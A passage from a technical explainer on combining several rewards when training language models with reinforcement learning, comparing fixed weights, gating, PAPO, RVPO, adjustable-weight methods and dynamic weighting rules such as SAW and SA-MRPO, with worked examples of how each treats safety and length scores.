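1. State the exchange in measurable terms. For example, a developer might accept 1 point less accuracy if 5 points more of the answers stay within a length limit.
2. Convert it to starting weights. If both scores are 0 or 1 and the training code adds the raw scores, this exchange gives length a weight of 0.2 for every 1 on correctness.
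3. Train a small sweep around that value. Weights that differ by a constant factor, such as 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, cover more ground than equal steps.
4. Score each trained policy on held-out prompts, plot one category against the other, and discard any policy that another one dominates.
5. Pick the policy with the best value under the stated exchange, then repeat that run and its neighbours with new random seeds.
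6. Check that a category improves as its weight rises. If it doesn't, the differences between the runs may be mostly luck.

Step 2 needs a correction when the code standardises each category first, because the weight on a raw score is then $w_k/\sigma_k$, where $\sigma_k$ is the category's spread within a group. To give the raw scores the relative values $v_k$, the developer has to set $w_k=v_k\sigma_k$, using the typical spread for each category. For example, if correctness has a relative value of 1 and a spread of 0.4, and length has a relative value of 0.2 and a spread of 0.3, the weights are 0.4 and 0.06, so length gets 0.15 times the weight of correctness.

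### When a lower weight changes little

Liu and colleagues ran such a sweep on mathematics with the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and gave the length reward a weight of 1.0, 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. Lowering the length weight to 0.75 and then 0.5 changed the share of over-length answers on AIME by 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points with GRPO, and by 1.3 and 0.6 points with GDPO. The share did not rise consistently between 0.75 and 0.5, and it clearly went up only at 0.25.

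The fixed-weight baselines that Lu and colleagues trained are similarly hard to steer. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, and lowered the accuracy weight from 0.5 to 0.25 while raising the other two equally. Besides GRPO, they used REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, and RLOO, which compares each response's reward with the average of the others. The table gives accuracy and response length, averaged over the best checkpoints of each run:

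| Algorithm | Accuracy weight 0.5 | Accuracy weight 0.334 | Accuracy weight 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 83.2%, 701 tokens | 83.2%, 687 tokens | 83.7%, 650 tokens |
| REINFORCE | 78.9%, 837 tokens | 79.8%, 872 tokens | 77.8%, 676 tokens |
| RLOO | 82.7%, 677 tokens | 82.0%, 720 tokens | 83.0%, 565 tokens |

Halving the accuracy weight lowered accuracy with only one of the three algorithms, by about one point. Responses got shorter, but not steadily, since equal weights gave the longest responses with REINFORCE and RLOO.

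Liu and colleagues attribute their result to the difference in difficulty between the two goals. A model can learn to stop before 4,000 tokens much more easily than it can learn to solve competition problems, so it gets the length reward first, whatever the weight. On a smaller model, both GRPO and GDPO reached nearly the maximum score for length within about the first 100 of 500 training steps, and correctness dropped during that period.

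A short calculation suggests why the change came only at 0.25. Suppose the model solves a problem with probability $p_s$ if it stays within the limit and $p_l$ if it runs over. With a weight of 1 on correctness and $w$ on length, the expected reward is $p_s+w$ for a short answer and $p_l$ for a long one. Running over the limit therefore pays only if

$$p_l-p_s>w$$

At a weight of 1 it can never pay. At 0.5, extra length has to raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 50 percentage points, which probably happens on few problems. At 0.25 the requirement is 25 points, and more problems meet it. (Normalisation changes the exact thresholds, particularly in GDPO.)

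### Paying one reward only when another passes

Liu and colleagues then made the length reward conditional on correctness. In general, a gated reward for category $k$ equals $r_k$ when the reward for another category, $r_l$, reaches a threshold $t$, and is zero otherwise.

In this case an answer earned the length reward only if it was both short and correct. These are the results for the same 7-billion-parameter model, with both weights at 1. The averages cover five mathematics benchmarks, including AIME:

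| Training | AIME accuracy | AIME over the limit | Average accuracy | Average over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% | 68.0% | 54.2% |
| GRPO, ungated | 50.2% | 2.1% | 68.3% | 0.9% |
| GRPO, gated | 53.3% | 29.2% | 68.3% | 10.7% |
| GDPO, ungated | 53.1% | 0.2% | 68.9% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, gated | 57.7% | 12.3% | 70.3% | 4.9% |

With GDPO, gating turned a loss of accuracy on AIME into a gain, and most answers still stayed within the length limit. The improvement from 53.1% to 57.7% equals between one and two of the exam's 30 problems. With GRPO, gating relaxed the limit much more, but average accuracy stayed the same.

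Whether the gated policy is better depends on how the developer values accuracy relative to compliance with the limit. On AIME, gating raised GDPO's accuracy by 4.6 points and lowered its compliance by 12.1 points. The ungated version is therefore better only if the developer values a point of compliance at more than 0.38 points of accuracy. A developer who considers 5 points of compliance equal to 1 point of accuracy would be better off with the gated version.

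The weight also became more predictable. As Liu and colleagues lowered it from 1.0 to 0.25, over-length answers rose steadily with both algorithms, on AIME and on the easier MATH benchmark. Under gating, a short answer has an expected reward of $p_s(1+w)$, so running over the limit pays if $p_l/p_s-1>w$. What matters is now the relative improvement in the chance of a correct answer, not the difference in percentage points. Three invented problems show the effect:

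| Chance correct if short | Chance correct if long | Ungated: a long answer pays if $w$ is below | Gated: a long answer pays if $w$ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| 40% | 70% | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 95% | 0.05 | 0.06 |

Without the gate, lowering the weight from 1.0 to 0.25 changes the best behaviour on only one of these problems, and only near the end of the sweep. With the gate, the model can think at length about the hardest problem at every weight in the sweep, and the best behaviour on the middle problem changes at 0.75. A real dataset has problems of many difficulties, so their thresholds would be spread across the range and behaviour would change gradually. Gating also removes the reward for short answers to problems the model can't solve, where stopping early is otherwise the only way to score.

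A gate works the same way, with safety as the first priority. On the sleeping-tablet question, response A scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and B scores 0.4 and 0.9. If a response receives its helpfulness reward only when its safety score is at least 0.5, A keeps only its weighted safety score and loses to B at any choice of weights. But a response with a safety score of 0.51 receives its full helpfulness reward and one with 0.49 receives none, so small errors by the safety scorer near the threshold can outweigh large differences in quality.

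### Llama 2's switch and later recipes

Meta used a related rule in 2023 for Llama 2, a family of openly released chat models. The company trained one reward model for safety and another for helpfulness, each giving a score from 0 to 1, and used only one of the two scores for each response:

$$R_c=\begin{cases}R_{\text{safety}} & \text{if the prompt is tagged as a safety prompt, or } R_{\text{safety}}<0.15\\ R_{\text{helpfulness}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

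Meta then converted the result back to an unbounded scale and standardised it, partly to balance it against the policy KL penalty.

Under this rule, if the sleeping-tablet prompt has a safety tag, B wins on safety by 0.9 to 0.3. If it doesn't, both responses score above the 0.15 safety threshold, so A wins on helpfulness by 0.9 to 0.4. The rule needs no weights, but on prompts without the tag, a response earns no extra reward for safety above the threshold.

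More recent developers combine their signals in different ways. In *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026) list DeepSeek's R1 as a method that adds signals and Microsoft AI's 2026 technical report on its MAI-Thinking-1 model as one that uses gating. Liu and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V3.2 subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. Categories with a wide raw spread then count for more, which would affect how to interpret any disclosed weights.

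### Stopping a secondary category from reversing the first

Yuan and colleagues criticise both weights and gates. A low weight makes the secondary category overturn the primary one less often, but can't rule it out, because the sizes of the two advantages vary between responses. A gate protects the primary category but ignores all differences in the secondary category among responses that fail the primary one.

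Their method, Primary Advantage Policy Optimization (PAPO), standardises the two categories separately and combines them unequally. Let $A_p$ be the primary advantage, $A_s$ the secondary one and $\alpha$ the secondary weight. If the two have the same sign, PAPO adds them as usual, giving $A_p+\alpha A_s$. If they conflict, it uses

$$A=A_p\left[1-\tanh\left(\frac{\alpha|A_s|}{|A_p|}\right)\right]$$

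(The full formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator.) The tanh function rises from 0 towards 1 without reaching it, so the bracket is always positive. A conflicting secondary category can therefore shrink the primary advantage almost to zero but can't change its sign. With $A_p=-0.5$, $A_s=0.8$ and $\alpha=1$, an ordinary sum gives +0.3 and reinforces the response, while PAPO gives −0.04. The two methods nearly agree when the conflict is weak. With $A_p=-1$ and $A_s=0.2$, both give −0.80 to two decimal places.

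PAPO standardises the results again within the group. This can change the sign of an individual advantage, but every response with a positive primary advantage still ranks above every response with a negative one.

Four answers to one mathematics problem show how this differs from gating. Two are correct, two are short, and the secondary weight is 1. These are the combined advantages before the last standardising step:

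| Answer | GDPO, ungated | GDPO, gated | PAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 2.00 | 2.73 | 2.00 |
| Correct and long | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Wrong and short | 0.00 | −1.58 | −0.24 |
| Wrong and long | −2.00 | −1.58 | −2.00 |

Without a gate, GDPO treats a long correct answer and a short wrong one alike. Both alternatives rank correct answers first. PAPO also ranks short wrong answers above long wrong ones, which may save computation but may also teach the model to give up early.

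PAPO's guarantee doesn't cover groups in which all the primary scores are equal. If every answer is wrong, for example, each primary advantage is zero and only $\alpha A_s$ remains. The last standardising step then removes $\alpha$, so length alone determines the update, at full strength. By contrast, a gate on correctness gives no signal in such a group. Developers who use PAPO might therefore want to drop any group with equal primary scores.

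Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for correct answers first and answers of at most 8,000 tokens second. They describe their GDPO baseline as a gating method. The averages cover six mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Average accuracy | Within the limit | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4% | 56.7% | 85.4% |
| GRPO | 51.0% | 81.2% | 84.4% |
| GDPO | 50.9% | 77.6% | 85.2% |
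| PAPO with GRPO | 59.9% | 87.6% | 89.8% |
| PPO | 43.6% | 76.9% | 85.0% |
| PAPO with PPO | 56.6% | 80.3% | 89.6% |

PAPO's nine-point lead over GRPO and GDPO probably overstates the benefit, because each benchmark counts equally, however few problems it contains. On AIME 2024, PAPO scores 70.0% and GRPO 46.7%, a difference of seven problems. On MATH-500, which has 500 problems, PAPO leads by about five points, which is still large compared with most results in this area.

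For PPO, Yuan and colleagues apply the same formula to each token, since two categories can agree at one point in a response and conflict at another. The value network needs two outputs, one for each category's expected reward. In an ablation on mathematics, adding the second output raised accuracy from 54.5% to 55.7%, and adding the PAPO formula raised it further to 61.1%.

On a test of tool use, with accuracy as the first priority and few tool calls as the second, PAPO reached 89.9% accuracy and GRPO reached 87.7%. Both made 0.33 calls per query. Yuan and colleagues also put safety first and helpfulness second for two 7-billion-parameter models that answer questions about images. They report safer responses without much loss of helpfulness.

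PAPO and gating both rank one category above another, but neither sets a required level for the higher-ranked category. A developer with a specific requirement, such as at most 1% unsafe responses, can target it directly using a constraint with a learned multiplier.

### What fixed weights can and cannot reach

Lu and colleagues rely on the theorem that fixed weights miss the inward-curving parts of a Pareto front. The theorem is correct, but it may not apply to language models, because the front formed by the average rewards of all possible policies has no such parts.

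For one prompt, a policy's expected score in category $k$ is

$$J_k(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r_k(x,y)$$

The expected score in each category is linear in the policy's probabilities. If a developer picks policy $\pi_1$ with probability $\lambda$ and $\pi_2$ otherwise, the mixture is itself a policy, and its expected score in each category $k$ is $\lambda J_k(\pi_1)+(1-\lambda)J_k(\pi_2)$. Every point on the straight line between two achievable points is also achievable, so the set of achievable scores is convex. Each Pareto-optimal point of a convex set maximizes the weighted sum for some choice of non-negative weights.

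The same result holds for more general reinforcement learning problems, where an agent takes many actions. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that when policies can act at random, the achievable values form a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces, so solving the weighted problem for every set of weights finds all the Pareto-optimal policies. *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* (2024) relies on an equivalent result for robots, and *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) uses only weighted sums because they recover the full Pareto front when it is convex.

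The result requires random choice, so it doesn't cover a model that always outputs its most likely token. On a flat face, many policies tie under the same weights, and a plain weighted sum can't select one of them. The policy KL penalty breaks these ties by making the optimum unique.

A real language model also can't represent every policy, and training may not find the best one it can represent, so the policies that training reaches can leave gaps. The difficulty Lu and colleagues describe must come from these limits. If changing the weights during training gives better results, as they report, this is evidence that the change helps optimisation, not that fixed weights lack a good solution.

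However, the convexity argument is about average scores, while each user receives a single response. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, W, X and Y, with the same scores as the policies of those names in the earlier table (0.9 and 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.2 and 0.9). If the reference model gives them equal probability, $\beta$ is 0.1 and both weights are 0.5, the optimal policy produces W and Y 38% of the time each and X 23% of the time. This policy averages 0.54 in both categories, higher than X's 0.5, but more than three in four users get an unbalanced response.

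No fixed weights make X the most likely response. A developer who wants X to be the most likely has to combine the category scores nonlinearly, for example by taking the lower of the two. W and Y then each score 0.2, X scores 0.5, and the optimal policy gives X a probability of 91%.

### Penalising uneven responses

RVPO, the method of Montero and colleagues, applies a softer version of this idea to standardised scores. For a response with scores $z_1,\dots,z_K$, its advantage is

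$$A=-\frac1k\ln\left(\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{-kz_j}\right)$$

The number $k$ sets how much the weakest categories count. As $k$ approaches zero, the formula becomes the ordinary average, as in GDPO with equal weights. As $k$ grows, the formula approaches the response's lowest score across categories. For small $k$, it is approximately the average minus $k/2$ times the variance of those scores.

A response with standardised scores of +1 and −1 in two categories has the same average as one that scores zero in both. With $k=1$, RVPO gives the uneven response −0.43 and the even one 0. RVPO also makes an improvement in the uneven response's weaker category help more than an equal improvement in its stronger one. The weaker category has 88% of the influence at $k=1$ and 98% at $k=2$.

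Unlike PAPO, RVPO treats the categories symmetrically. In the four-answer example, a correct long answer and a wrong short answer both get −0.43, so RVPO is better suited to categories that are all necessary than to a strict ranking. Its scores are also relative to the group. If every response is equally unsafe, they all get a standardised safety score of zero, and RVPO doesn't detect the failure.

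Montero and colleagues tested RVPO on the medical questions described earlier, using models of three sizes and repeating every run with five random seeds. They raised $k$ from 0.5 to 2.0 during training. The table gives the average HealthBench score at the best checkpoint and at the end:

| Method | 3 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, one overall judge score | 0.167 / 0.072 | 0.196 / 0.160 | 0.242 / 0.143 |
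| GDPO | 0.178 / 0.111 | 0.192 / 0.022 | 0.207 / 0.042 |
| Lowest score only | 0.180 / 0.136 | 0.190 / 0.041 | 0.243 / 0.157 |
| RVPO | 0.180 / 0.154 | 0.214 / 0.152 | 0.254 / 0.217 |

RVPO's main benefit over GDPO was a smaller decline late in training. Its advantage at the best checkpoint was small for the smallest model and larger for the others. In single runs with the 7-billion-parameter model, RVPO scored higher than GDPO on accuracy, completeness and context awareness, but lower on communication and instruction following.

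The comparison may be too favourable to RVPO because GDPO's priorities cancelled out in these runs, as explained earlier. In the one run where they took effect, the 7-billion-parameter model finished at 0.213, above RVPO's average of 0.152. For that model, asking the judge for one overall score also worked about as well as RVPO at the end of training.

RVPO requires choosing $k$ instead of weights, and $k$ is hard to get right. In single runs, raising $k$ from 0.5 to 2.0 gave a final score of 0.204, and raising it from 1.0 to 2.0 gave 0.000. Montero and colleagues chose the schedule for $k$ using results on the same medical benchmark, then used it unchanged for the other two model sizes.

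Focusing on the weakest category could also give a faulty scorer more influence. To test this, Montero and colleagues reversed half of one criterion's judgements. The criterion's influence rose to 1.19 times an equal share under RVPO and 2.10 times under the lowest-score rule. Neither increase measurably affected HealthBench scores.

With only two rewards, one for tool calls and one for their format, RVPO learned the format faster than GDPO but ended with about the same accuracy. Both reached 71.9% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and with a 3-billion-parameter model RVPO reached 80.4% and GDPO 80.7%.

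### Keeping the weights adjustable after training

In all the methods so far, the developer chooses one trade-off before training. An alternative is to train once and choose the weights when the model is in use, which would also make a sweep over weights take much less compute.

Rewarded soups, introduced by Ramé and colleagues in 2023, was an early way to do this for language models. It trains a separate policy for each category from the same starting model, then takes a weighted average of their parameters. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, each parameter of the merged model is 0.7 times its value in the helpfulness policy plus 0.3 times its value in the safety policy. This works because models fine-tuned from the same starting model can often be averaged without losing their abilities, but the result is not guaranteed to be the best policy for those weights.

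Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, train a single policy that reads the weights in its prompt. Their method, MO-ODPO, repeats these steps:

1. It draws a random set of weights that sum to one, rounded to one decimal place, and writes them at the start of the prompt.
2. The policy writes two responses.
3. A reward model for each category scores both responses without seeing the weights.
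4. The weighted sum of the scores determines which response is better.
5. The update makes the better response more likely relative to the worse one.

The update uses Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of responses and needs no advantages. With $x'$ for the prompt including its weights, and $y^+$ and $y^-$ for the better and worse response, it minimises

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x')}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x')}\right)$$

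The same pair of responses can therefore be used to train opposite preferences, depending on the weights in the prompt. On the sleeping-tablet question, response A beats B by 0.72 to 0.55 when the weights are 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. If the weights are swapped, B wins by 0.75 to 0.48.

Gupta and colleagues tested MO-ODPO on helpfulness and harmlessness, and on two qualities of summaries, using small PaLM 2 models. They plotted each method's scores at 11 sets of weights. MO-ODPO's Pareto front dominated those of rewarded soups and two other prompt-based methods. A version of rewarded soups trained with DPO reached higher scores in each category alone, but its mixtures gave a worse trade-off.

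Because those plots use the training rewards, Gupta and colleagues also had Gemini 1.0 Ultra compare 1,000 responses at weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and at 0.2 and 0.8. MO-ODPO's win rate was 3 to 15 percentage points higher than those of the competing methods.

How often training draws extreme weights affects how well the policy can follow them. When Gupta and colleagues drew extreme weights too often in training for helpfulness and harmlessness, the policy could be helpful or harmless but couldn't balance the two. On summaries, the policy barely responded to the weights if too many of the draws were balanced. They had to choose the distribution of weights separately for each task.

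Adjustable weights also let someone turn safety down. In one example, two models were asked how to use a fake identity to get a job at a bank, with weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness. A prompt-based baseline trained with reinforcement learning suggested writing a fake résumé, while MO-ODPO advised against the plan and listed the risks. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that weights in the prompt guide the policy but do not guarantee its behavior, so a developer would still need to limit which weights users can choose.

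A more recent method combines policies through their outputs. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, start from the closed-form solution, in which a policy trained on one category gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r_k/\beta)$. If the weights sum to one, raising each such policy to the power of its weight and multiplying them gives

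$$\prod_k\Big[\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r_k/\beta}\Big]^{w_k}=\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\exp\left(\frac{\sum_k w_k r_k}{\beta}\right)$$

This policy is the target of training on the weighted sum. On the sleeping-tablet question with $\beta=0.1$, the log-odds of A over B are 5 for a helpfulness policy and −6 for a safety policy. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the mixture has log-odds of 3.5 − 1.8 = 1.7, so it picks A 85% of the time, as in the earlier table.

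Their method, PRISM, also trains one negative policy that favours responses failing in any category, and it steers away from that policy's choices. At each token, it combines the logits, the scores from which a model computes its next-token probabilities:

$$z=\sum_k\alpha_k z_k^{+}-\gamma z^{-},\qquad \sum_k\alpha_k-\gamma=1$$

The policies share one language model and differ mainly in a short learned prefix. Combining logits one token at a time only approximates multiplying the probabilities of whole responses, so the result doesn't exactly match the weighted sum.

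Liang and colleagues compared PRISM with GRPO and GDPO on models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. To test helpfulness and safety, they trained the larger model on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and scored its responses with reward models. PRISM averaged 3.41 on held-out Alpaca prompts, compared with 3.26 for GRPO and 3.20 for GDPO. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, it led GRPO by only 0.04. On tool calling, PRISM's accuracy was 53.5% and GDPO's was 52.1% by the benchmark's usual measure.

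PRISM's reported lead over GDPO on science questions is 8.0 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but one of PRISM's averages doesn't match the scores it summarises. Calculating it the same way as the others reduces the lead to about 2.6 points. For DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, PRISM still leads by nearly 18 points, mostly because it learned the required format better.

To test whether the weights worked, Liang and colleagues gave each of three tool-calling policies in turn a weight of 0.55 and the other two 0.25 each. Correctness, correct formatting and reasoning length were each highest when the policy for that quality had the largest weight. This result passes the check in step 6 of the procedure, but it covers only three settings over a narrow range of weights.

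The three approaches have different costs:

| Method | What the developer trains for $K$ categories | Where the weights apply | Extra cost in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | $K$ separate policies | Model parameters | A new merged model for each set of weights |
| MO-ODPO | One policy | Prompt | A slightly longer prompt |
| PRISM | One shared model with $K+1$ prefixes | Logits | $K+1$ times the computation for each token |

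PRISM runs its policies in parallel, so the added computation need not slow responses much if the hardware has spare capacity. For a product that uses the same trade-off for every user, a developer could try different weights with any of these methods and then train an ordinary policy with the chosen weights.

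## Adjusting the weights during training by a rule

Fixed weights don't adjust as the model gets better at some categories than at others, so several methods recompute the weights during training. Some use only the scores, which takes almost no extra computation. Others compare the categories' gradients, the directions in which each category would change the model's parameters.

### Why some categories are learned first

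Some categories improve more slowly than others because they are harder to learn. In the mathematics runs of Liu and colleagues, the model learned to write short answers long before its correctness stopped improving. The range of each reward also matters. When He and colleagues trained a tool-calling model using GRPO with equal weights, correctness levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, while the format score stayed near zero until then and improved later. Format is the simpler requirement, but correctness probably dominated the early updates because the format reward had a narrower range.

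Once a category is nearly saturated, its weight has no effect in groups where all the responses tie on it, but in other groups the small remaining differences still affect the update. He and colleagues give an example with four responses and two categories. In the nearly saturated category, one response scores 0.03 above average and another 0.03 below. In the other category, one response scores 0.04, the policy's first partial success, and the rest score zero. If the successful response is also the one 0.03 below average in the saturated category, the two effects cancel and its GRPO advantage is zero. The response whose only merit is scoring 0.03 above average in the saturated category gets +1.63. This argument fits noisy judge scores better than exact safety rules, because the rare failures those rules detect are real.

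### SAW: weighting by relative spread

He and colleagues' method, Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting (SAW), measures how much a category still varies using the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation divided by the mean:

$$\mathrm{CV}_k=\frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k+\delta},\qquad \omega_k=\frac{\mathrm{CV}_k}{\sum_l \mathrm{CV}_l}$$

Here $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ cover every response in the batch, not just one group, and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. At each training step, SAW works as follows:

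1. It shifts any category that can have zero or negative rewards, by subtracting the lowest possible reward and adding $\delta$.
2. It calculates each category's CV and the weights $\omega_k$. If all the CVs are close to zero, it uses equal weights.
3. With GRPO, it multiplies the raw rewards by these weights before adding them. With GDPO, it multiplies the standardised scores by $n\,\omega_k$, where $n$ is the number of categories, so that the weights average 1.

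SAW keeps no record of earlier steps, so the weights depend only on the current batch.

Dividing by the mean makes the CV independent of a score's units, but not of its zero point. Suppose correctness scores run from −3 to 3, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Adding 3 to every score, so that the range starts at 0, lowers the CV from 0.75 to 0.30. A format check that 80% of responses pass already starts at 0 and keeps its CV of 0.50, so the shift moves correctness from the larger weight to the smaller one. He and colleagues write that the shift preserves the order of the categories. That may be true in their experiments, but this example shows that it isn't true in general.

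A learned reward model has no lowest possible score, so He et al. suggest using the lowest score in the batch. One terrible response can then reduce the category's weight. If the mean is 2, the standard deviation is 1 and the lowest score is −1, the CV is 0.33. An outlier at −8 in a large batch would lower it to about 0.10.

The table gives overall accuracy on the Berkeley tool-calling benchmark. The last column is for the gradient-based method of Lu and colleagues:

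| Algorithm and model size | Equal weights | SAW | Gradient-based weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 1.5 billion | 32.55% | 33.53% | 33.41% |
| GRPO, 3 billion | 36.27% | 36.35% | 35.60% |
| GDPO, 1.5 billion | 33.82% | 34.02% | 33.93% |
| GDPO, 3 billion | 35.58% | 36.62% | 36.43% |

SAW's gains over equal weights range from 0.08 to 1.04 points. As in the earlier comparison, each figure is an average over four evaluation runs of one trained model, not over repeated training runs. SAW had a clearer effect on speed. The format reward plateaued earlier, while correctness improved at about the same rate.

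In the summarisation test, SAW raised the total score from 18.20 to 18.80 out of 20 with GRPO, and from 18.80 to 19.07 with GDPO. The same judge scored training and evaluation, so part of the gain may be a closer fit to how that judge scores. Neither experiment had more than two categories or included safety.

### What happens to safety at 98%

Suppose a safety rule gives 1 to a safe response and 0 to an unsafe one, and 98% of responses are safe. The standard deviation is √(0.98 × 0.02) = 0.14, so the CV is 0.14/0.98, or about 0.143. If helpfulness has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, its CV is 0.5. SAW then gives safety 0.143/(0.143 + 0.5) = 22% of the weight and helpfulness 78%.

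With GRPO, safety has even less influence, because these weights multiply raw scores and safety scores also have the smaller spread. If the spread within groups is similar to the spread across the batch, safety has about 14% of the combined influence, compared with 36% at equal nominal weights.

The CV is also much higher when successes are rare than when failures are rare. For a pass-or-fail score with pass rate $p$, it equals $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. A category that 2% of responses pass has a CV of 7 and would get 93% of the weight against the same helpfulness score. A category that 2% fail would get 22%, although the standard deviation is 0.14 in both cases. Giving more weight to rare successes makes sense for a new skill, where they are the responses to learn from, but for safety the few failures may matter most.

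The only unsafe response in the earlier group of 16 had standardised scores of +1.00 for helpfulness and −3.87 for safety. GDPO with equal weights gave it a total of −2.87 before the batch-wise step. SAW's weights are 1.56 for helpfulness and 0.44 for safety, so the total becomes 1.56 − 1.72 = −0.17. The update still suppresses the response, but only weakly. If its helpfulness score were +1.20, the update would reinforce it.

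He and colleagues have a reply to this kind of objection. A developer can multiply SAW's weights by static priority weights $\alpha_k$, and because the CV doesn't depend on a score's units, the priorities don't interfere with SAW's own calculation. In this example, a priority of 3.5 for safety and 1 for helpfulness makes the two final weights equal. But SAW keeps adjusting its part of the weight as the policy changes:

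| Share of safe responses | CV of safety | Safety's weight under SAW | Safety-to-helpfulness ratio with a priority of 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.33 | 40% | 2.3 |
| 98% | 0.14 | 22% | 1.0 |
| 99.9% | 0.03 | 6% | 0.2 |

The priority therefore sets the weight at only one level of safety. The weight rises if violations become more common, which is useful, but falls as they become rarer. This may suit a product that can tolerate occasional violations. If one violation in a thousand could cause serious harm, the developer needs to set a minimum weight for safety or exclude safety from the rule. DARA, the method described earlier that strengthens categories with few informative groups, would move the weight in the opposite direction.

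### Weighting by the room left to improve

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, measure saturation by how close a category's average score is to its maximum. Their method, SA-MRPO, starts from GDPO's standardised scores and changes only the weights:

$$s_k=\frac{\bar r_k-r_k^{\min}}{r_k^{\max}-r_k^{\min}},\qquad \tilde w_k=w_k\,(1-s_k)^{\gamma}$$

In this formula, $\bar r_k$ is the batch average and $w_k$ is the weight the developer chose. The exponent $\gamma$ sets how strongly saturation reduces the weight. At $\gamma=0$ the method is the same as GDPO.

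This rule can be much harsher on a nearly perfect category than SAW. With the same averages of 0.98 for safety and 0.5 for helpfulness, and equal weights at the start, safety ends up with these shares:

| Rule | Safety's share of the weight |
|---|---|
| GDPO, equal weights | 50% |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.25 | 31% |
| SAW | 22% |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.75 | 8% |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 1 | 4% |

Wang and colleagues prove that a large enough $\gamma$ can reverse the sign of a response's advantage. Say a response has a weighted advantage of size $a$ in the more saturated category and one of size $c$ in the other, with opposite signs and $a>c$. If the categories have $b_1$ and $b_2$ of their range left to gain, the sign changes at

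$$\gamma^*=\frac{\ln(a/c)}{\ln(b_2/b_1)}$$

For the one unsafe response, $a$ is 3.87 for safety and $c$ is 1.00 for helpfulness. Safety has 0.02 left to gain and helpfulness has 0.5, so the threshold is ln 3.87 / ln 25 = 0.42. Above this threshold, the update makes the unsafe response more likely. Wang and colleagues preferred 0.75 in their main comparison, where the saturated category was response length and a reversal did little harm.

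That comparison trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model for correct and short answers. Average accuracy covers four mathematics benchmarks, and the ± figures are standard deviations between training runs:

| Method | Average accuracy | Response length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GDPO | 42.6% ± 1.0 | 487 |
| SAW | 47.4% ± 1.7 | 855 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.75 | 49.9% ± 2.1 | 856 |

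GDPO shortened the answers so much that accuracy fell by 5 points. Both dynamic rules kept the answers longer and avoided most or all of that loss. SAW scored nearly 5 points higher than GDPO, a far larger gain than any its developers reported on tool calling. SA-MRPO scored another 2.5 points higher than SAW, but it has two training runs and SAW has three, so the difference could be chance. With three runs each, SA-MRPO also scored higher than SAW on the training reward's measure of correctness (0.533 to 0.510), with almost the same length reward.

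Two other recent rules did worse than plain GDPO in the same test. DVAO, which sets weights from the variance of the rewards, averaged 40.0%, and GD²PO, which masks conflicting advantages, averaged 39.5%. Focal Reward, a rule that also estimates saturation, reached 45.3% after Wang and colleagues adapted it to this task.

SA-MRPO may have succeeded simply because length had too much weight in GDPO. At the final average rewards, SA-MRPO's formula gives length about 0.26 times the weight of correctness. GDPO with a fixed length weight of 0.26 might have done as well, but the comparison doesn't include that run. The results support giving length less weight, but they don't establish that the weight has to change during training.

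SA-MRPO had a similar effect in other mathematics tests with single training runs. On Qwen2.5 models it was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, with the largest gain on AIME, from 11.5% to 16.5%. Its responses exceeded the length limit more often in ten comparisons, though never more than 1.7% of the time. On programming problems, the share of tests passed rose on three benchmarks and fell on the fourth. Programs crashed or failed to compile slightly more often on three of the four.

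A faulty scorer can keep a category's average reward low even when the policy has little room to improve, so the category may never look saturated. Wang and colleagues tested this by setting the length reward to zero for a fixed 30% of responses, whatever their length. Compared with training on clean rewards, correctness fell by 2.1 points with SA-MRPO at $\gamma=0.75$, 2.3 with SAW, 5.9 with GDPO and 10.2 with DVAO. The clean runs had gained only 10 to 12 points, so DVAO lost nearly all of its benefit. SA-MRPO and SAW lost less than fixed weights did, but each result comes from one run.

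### SPARD: weighting by recent progress

Zhi and colleagues take a different approach in SPARD and give more weight to categories that are currently improving. For each category, SPARD keeps running averages of the mean score $\mu$ and the spread $\sigma$, and defines the reliable gain between two points in training as

$$Q_t=(\mu_t-\beta\sigma_t)-(\mu_{t-1}-\beta\sigma_{t-1})$$

The spread term lowers the gain if scores become more scattered as they rise. SPARD then updates the weights by

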